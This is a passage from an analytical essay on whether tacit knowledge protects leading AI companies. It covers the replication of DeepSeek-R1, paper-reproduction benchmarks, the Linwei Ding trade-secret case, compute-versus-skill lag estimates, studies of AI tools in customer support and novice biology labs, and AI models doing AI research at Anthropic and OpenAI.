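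The main idea behind DeepSeek-R1's training is simple enough to explain in a conversation. DeepSeek released the model's weights and the code for running it, but not every detail of its training. Even so, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that many groups reached comparable performance using similar procedures and open data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out to rebuild the whole training process, while a Berkeley project called TinyZero focused on keeping the cost low.

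The copies were usually much smaller than R1. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes one with about 7 billion weights that solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3 per cent) in a 2024 American mathematics competition. R1, which has 671 billion weights, scored about 80 per cent. The copiers also started from base models that others had trained, and some trained their models on R1's answers. They showed that competent groups can learn a post-training method from a paper within about three months, but they did not have to repeat the pretraining.

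### What a paper leaves out

Much of the work of training a model is finding faults. Ordinary software often stops when it contains a mistake, but in 2019 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, warned that neural network training tends to fail silently. In one of his examples, a programmer adds mirror images of the training pictures but forgets to reverse their labels. The network can learn to recognise the mirrored pictures and compensate, so it still works fairly well and nobody notices the mistake.

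Faulty equipment also disrupts large training runs. In 2022 Meta published its engineers' logbook for the language model OPT-175B, which they had trained for about two months on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the model's error suddenly rose, they went back to a saved version and resumed training with smaller adjustments at each step. The logbook puts some of this experience into writing, but readers still have to recognise when their own run is going wrong.

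The efficiency of a training method also depends on the data. RAND describes an imaginary company whose data researchers need to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe varies with the mix of data. A thief who had the recipe but different data would have to run experiments to learn the same thing.

Records of failure could save a rival some of these experiments, but researchers publish few of them. DeepSeek's paper, a partial exception, reports that the team tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, and searching through possible answers as a game-playing program does, but had trouble making either method work at scale. Rivals could learn from the paper about two methods that would probably not work, whereas Soviet computer designers had no such warning about multilayer circuit boards.

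### Repeating papers from their text

Edward Raff tested how much a reader can learn from a typical machine-learning paper by trying to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 64 per cent, in a long-running effort reported in 2019.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents, programs that can write and run code by themselves, to repeat the research in 20 papers from scratch. The best agent, now well out of date, met 21 per cent of the weighted criteria. On three of the papers, people with or studying for machine-learning doctorates reached 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. The time limit must partly explain their low score, since an expert needs at least several days to repeat one of these papers.

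The preparation for the test is better evidence about tacit knowledge. Starace and colleagues had to add clarifications from the original authors to each paper, because the text alone left too much unclear. The Dutch psychologists who repeated earlier experiments also had to ask the original authors what their instructions meant.

More recently, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from a 2025 conference. The best agent reproduced 41 per cent of the papers released with code, data and weights. The best result was 27 per cent without the weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15 per cent without code. The lower result without code is consistent with code containing details that the text leaves out, though an agent without code also has more work to do.

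Even with everything available, the agents failed on most papers, so their lack of competence was probably a bigger problem than missing details. Failed attempts used on average only 29 per cent of their computing allowance, so a shortage of computing power was not the cause. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test any agent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and stronger agents might have done better.

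In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) got much better results by requiring an agent to keep detailed records and pass checks before it could finish. In twelve runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 of its targets without the papers' original code. But it chose both the targets and the standards for meeting them. The papers dated from 2016 to 2023 and some were very well known, so the model behind the agent may already have learned about them in training.

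Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tried to recover the details that papers leave out, using Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. They treated a detail as relational if their system could find it in the code of papers that the target paper cited, as somatic if the system had to run the program to see what went wrong, and as collective if it had to compare many related projects. On 40 papers, the results were on average within about 10 per cent of those from the original authors' code.

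This suggests that much of what a paper omits can be found in code or learned through trial and error. However, Li and colleagues count an omission as tacit knowledge only if their system could recover it with all these resources. Their definition therefore excludes any skill the system could not recover, which is the kind that would best protect a lead. They also use the terms more loosely than Collins does.

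These tests probably make training a leading model look easier to copy than it is. Academic authors write for colleagues who may want to build on their work, while leading companies have reasons to leave out what rivals most need. The experiments are also tiny compared with training a leading model. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded any that needed more than 96 hours on a single H100 chip.

### Stolen files and hired engineers

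Thieves have tried to steal the engineering know-how that papers leave out. In January 2026 a jury found that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had stolen more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about the systems Google uses to train large models. The secrets covered Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

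Ding had founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that described his experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding was promoting a new company, so he had a reason to make the task sound easy. Prosecutors had to prove that he took the secrets, not that Zhisuan could use them, so the case does not settle how much they would have helped.

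In August the judge overturned Ding's convictions for economic espionage because prosecutors had not shown that he knew he would benefit the Chinese government. His convictions for stealing trade secrets stood, and according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

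A company can often acquire skills legally by hiring people. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, and other staff. A federal judge in California permanently dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI had induced Li to take trade secrets. According to Sabah's *Elon Musk'ın şirketi xAI'ın 'ticari sırlarını çaldığı' iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü*, the judge said xAI had treated asking a recruit about past experience as equivalent to obtaining secrets.

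California law also makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, so an AI company there would struggle to get a court order like the one that kept Liang Mong-song away from Samsung. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises companies that hire from rivals to have new staff certify that they are not bringing confidential information. An engineer could sign this honestly and still bring years of judgment about which experiments are worth running.

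### Fewer chips or less skill?

A rival may also lag because it has fewer chips, even if it knows everything the leader does. RAND puts the improvement in methods at about threefold a year and the growth in the computing power used to train leading models at about fivefold. Together they make training about 15 times more effective each year. Suppose a rival uses the same methods as the leader, has one kth of its computing power and improves at the same rate. If a model's ability depends only on methods and computing power, then

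lag in months = 12 × log k / log 15

Epoch found that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. Having only 40% of the leader's computing power would by itself put a rival about that far behind, so the gap doesn't prove that the followers have less skill.

DeepSeek did better than this formula predicts. RAND reports that V3 and R1 were competitive with the leading American models on several benchmarks while using about a tenth of the computing power. With equal methods, DeepSeek should have been about ten months behind, but R1 came out only four months after o1. RAND mentions that DeepSeek may have had better methods or taken a shortcut through distillation.

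The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's total computing power is uncertain. The company reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run for V3, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

Chips and skill are also hard to separate because researchers develop judgment by running experiments, which need chips. A team with a tenth of the computing power can try fewer ideas, so its researchers may gradually fall behind in skill. Export controls could therefore slow a rival by limiting both its computing power and its researchers' skill, although a shortage of chips also gives those researchers a strong reason to find more efficient methods.

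Companies with plenty of chips are a better test of whether skill matters. Meta was one of the largest buyers of AI chips, yet its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. That summer it set up a new laboratory and offered very large sums to researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, including three who had moved together from Google to OpenAI only months earlier. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after opening.

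Llama 4 is good evidence that chips alone do not produce a leading model, although its weakness could be due to poor management rather than missing skill. The hiring is weaker evidence, because Meta was also spending much more on computing power at the time. Still, nine months is short compared with the roughly two years SMIC took to start making FinFET chips after hiring Liang. Meta already had far more of what its recruits needed than SMIC did, including chips, data and thousands of engineers.

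## Whether AI models can carry skills that documents could not

Meta had to hire researchers to get what they knew, as Samsung and SMIC had done with chip engineers. But if training puts some of an expert's unwritten skill into an AI model's weights, a rival could get that skill by copying the weights, without meeting the expert.

### From examples to weights

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) explains why a model might hold tacit skill. An ordinary program does only what a programmer has spelled out, so for decades computers could take over only tasks that somebody could describe exactly. A machine-learning model works out what to do from examples. If a manager asks a language model for an email refusing an employee a pay rise, it will probably write something polite and professional, although no programmer has defined a professional tone. Few people could define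 it, including those who write such emails well.

The argument that models can spread tacit knowledge has five steps:

1. Skilled people leave records of their work, such as conversations, code and decisions, and these reflect skill that they cannot explain.
2. A model that trains on enough of these records learns to do some of the work as they would.
3. The model stores what it has learned in its weights.
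4. Anybody who has the weights can copy them exactly.
5. The skill can therefore reach people who have never worked with anyone who had it.

The third and fourth steps are not in much doubt. The first two are harder to establish, and the conclusion depends on them.

If the argument is right, a model's weights are neither clearly tacit nor clearly explicit knowledge. They can be stored and copied like any other data, but people can't read them as instructions. Like a PCR machine, they let people use a skill they never learned. But engineers had to understand PCR well enough to automate it, whereas a developer can train a model on experts' work without understanding how the experts do it. By Jerry Fodor's argument, such a model would be a written answer to the question of how the task is done, though no apprentice could learn the task by reading it.

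The argument might fail for some of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge, which somebody could tell but has not told, should be the easiest for a model to pick up, because people's work often contains traces of it. Somatic knowledge may leave no trace. The Glasgow physicists' notebook recorded whose grease they had used on the thread, but a model trained on it would not learn to judge how much was enough. Collective knowledge changes as the group changes, so a model will gradually lose touch with it after its training data end. Scientists also rarely write down which colleagues' results they distrust.

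The same limit could protect companies that use AI services. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, warn that AI developers have strong incentives to learn their customers' business from what the customers type and then compete with them. They say it is unclear whether any developer does this, and they accept that the necessary knowledge may be tacit and impossible to piece together from those inputs. But a trade secret that did get into a model's weights would be much harder to remove than a database record, and a judge would be unlikely to order a whole model deleted.

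### Customer support

Technical support by text chat is a good place to look for the effect, because the record contains nearly everything a skilled worker does for the customer. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small American companies with business software. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average. The best agents tended to ask more questions before diagnosing the problem, which took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong one. Support companies normally pass on such habits in person. The study cites an industry estimate that the average supervisor spends at least 20 hours a week coaching weaker agents.

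The software company gave its agents a tool that suggested replies during a chat and offered links to internal technical documents. The tool's developer had further trained one of OpenAI's language models on past chats, labeled with how each had turned out and whether the agent was a top performer. The agents could ignore the suggestions.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because it had a limited budget and only two people to train the agents. At any time, therefore, some agents had the tool and others on the same team did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a regression that, in simplified form, is

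chats resolved per hour = agent's usual level + month effect + experience effect + β × (1 with the tool, 0 without) + error

The month effect covers things like tax season, and β is the effect of the tool. Agents who got the tool went from resolving about 2.0 chats an hour to 2.5, a 25 per cent rise, but some of them would have improved anyway. The regression estimate of the tool's own effect was 15 per cent.

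Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30 per cent. Agents with two months in the job did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months did without it. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. One would expect this pattern if the tool had passed on the best agents' habits, since those agents already had them. The economists called their evidence that it had done so "suggestive" in the study's 2023 abstract.

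Two other results support their interpretation. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. During outages, when the software made no suggestions, agents who had used it still did better than they had before getting it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. So at least some of the skill had passed from the model to the agents.

However, the tool also provided explicit knowledge, and new agents may have gained mainly from finding the right technical document sooner. In the study, the agents' English also improved. Any fluent language model would have had that effect, and better English alone could make weaker agents sound more like stronger ones. The cleanest test would compare this tool with one whose training data left out the top performers.

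The gains were largest for relatively rare problems. One agent may see such a problem only a few times, but a model can learn from every agent who has handled it. No coach has that much experience, so the tool may have given new agents help that even an excellent teacher could not.

A company that uses such a tool could weaken its own source of skill. The top agents came to follow the suggestions more often, although this made their chats slightly worse. If the best workers contribute fewer answers of their own, later versions of the model will have less to learn from. Workers may also hide what they know, and *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) cites research on how awareness of AI affects this behavior.

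More recent work tries to put the model's skill into words. According to *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model can study experts' decisions, describe the tacit knowledge behind them and so help novices. Codifying knowledge this way could be much cheaper than interviewing experts who cannot explain what they do. Leading companies in Japan have begun pilot projects that use AI to pass on workplace skills, according to *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026), although until recently companies had mostly used it for knowledge that was already explicit. The companies hope to preserve these skills this way, but the pilots have not yet shown that it works.

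### Laboratory biology

Bodily skill matters much more in a biology laboratory, where results depend heavily on whether researchers test the model or the person using it.

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers laboratory methods and how to work out what went wrong in an experiment. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. The subject is close to what Collins studied, because scientists usually learn this kind of troubleshooting at the bench. The strongest AI models do better than experts on tests like this one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam, a new AI model, among the highest scorers. But Beam's developers did not use the 172 questions that need images, and the report describes the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a project from start to finish.

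Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, including YouTube, but no AI models. The other could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with unlimited attempts and no teaching apart from safety training and a general introduction to language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

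The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, though the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages across the tasks, and more of the AI group got through at 21 of them.

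They later combined all the tasks in a single statistical model, which estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of beginners would succeed without AI, about 28 per cent would succeed with it, with an interval from 15 to 52 per cent. The interval for the multiplier includes 1, so the result is consistent with AI giving no help.

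The trial was too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the sequence. So few people did that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. It does show that the benefit in the laboratory was much smaller than the models' test scores might suggest.

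Tacit knowledge explains part of this. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or judging cell health by eye, better from a demonstration than from text. Even so, 40 per cent of the AI group never sent a model an image. Like visitors to laser laboratories, the beginners also rarely knew which questions mattered. Experts wrote the test's questions in technical language, but a beginner has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer.

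Other failures did not involve tacit knowledge. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and people who lacked the background to spot the error ordered them. All the models in the trial are now out of date, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what AI could make possible.

More than half of the trial's internet group managed to grow cells using videos, written sources and practice, although researchers had expected this to be hard without a mentor. Some skills that laboratories usually teach in person may therefore also be easier to learn alone than people assume, if learners have enough time and materials.

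### AI research

The work of AI companies leaves an unusually full digital record, and much of that work is writing code, which a computer can test. Models should be good at this work according to the argument about examples and weights, and the companies' own measures suggest that they are.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes several such measures. In September the company added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages.

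| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | It counts the amount of code, and people still direct and review the work |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | Anthropic set the goal and the checks in advance |
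| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone off course, and another Claude model was the judge |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | The field has no standard method, and AI may be a poor judge of AI's work |

The speed-up test is the most objective of the four because the speed of the code can be measured. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* attributes the caution about the 26 per cent to Anthropic. Claude did more than 90 per cent of the work at the level of collaborator or above, but none of it with full autonomy.

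OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar picture. The company announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

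Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers find out why their experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests for technical help in a main internal channel. At Anthropic, an employee said that people now ask Claude for small favours they once asked of colleagues, such as getting a script to run. Knowing where to look for a silent fault in a training run is the sort of tacit skill that colleagues pass on in person, and models seem to be taking over part of the colleagues' role.

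In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two papers that were not yet public and gave each paper's research questions to a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to AI chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents had written. The agents did all of the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nearly all of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

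But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course, partly because the reviews mixed the fatal flaws with many minor ones. Nuclear weapons designers had needed much the same judgment when factories asked them which scratches on a part mattered.

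Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have since appeared, and the team plans to test some of them.

Their result conflicts less with Anthropic's measures than it seems to, because Anthropic's 64 per cent figure covers single decisions, in which Claude saw the work so far and proposed the next step. The agents in the experiment had to make many such decisions and notice after several days that their whole approach was failing. Anthropic says people are still better at recognising when an approach is a dead end, choosing problems and deciding which results to trust.

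How much this missing judgment matters depends on what drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with engineers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models may learn research judgment as they have learned other skills. If most progress is incremental, models can already do much of the work behind it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improvement towards a fixed goal.

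### What a copied model would carry

A thief who stole the weights of an older model got its abilities but not the means to build its successor. As models get better at their makers' research, a thief would also get more of the know-how for building the next one.

A simple calculation shows how the value of the copy would grow. Suppose the copied model takes over a share s of the rival's research work at no cost in staff time and saves nothing on the rest. The same staff can then do

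1 / (1 − s)

times as much. If s is 26 per cent, they do about 1.35 times as much work. At 75 per cent they do 4 times as much, and at 90 per cent 10 times. In a poll in March 2026, the median estimate among 130 people in Anthropic's research teams was that its best model let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The calculation also leaves out computing power, which limits how many experiments anybody can run. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time, and a rival with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies.

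Meanwhile, the leader's staff may lose some of the skill that the model gains. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. If unused skills decay here too, more of a company's know-how will be in a file that others can steal and less in people whom rivals would have to hire. The support agents kept some of their gains when their software broke down, which suggests that the loss isn't inevitable, but they were still handling the conversations themselves.

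It is unproven that the weights contain the know-how. Inside Anthropic and OpenAI, agents work with the company's code, its records of past experiments and colleagues who correct them. When an agent finds the fault in a training run, it may be using what it learned in training or what it has just read in an internal document. A thief who took only the weights would get what the agent learned in training but not the internal documents.

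The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues worked outside Anthropic with ordinary tools and the public web, so their engineering skill evidently came with the model. But much of that skill may be general competence that any good programmer has, and neither project required the agents to train a leading model. The experiment therefore does not show that Claude carries the methods Anthropic keeps secret. Whether it does probably depends on how much of the company's internal work goes into the training data.

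Open-weight models could be used to test this without a theft. Outsiders with plenty of chips but little experience of large training runs could try to build an equally good model with the open model's help, but without its developer's internal documents or staff. If they succeeded much sooner than similar teams without the model, this would be good evidence that weights can carry the skill of making models.
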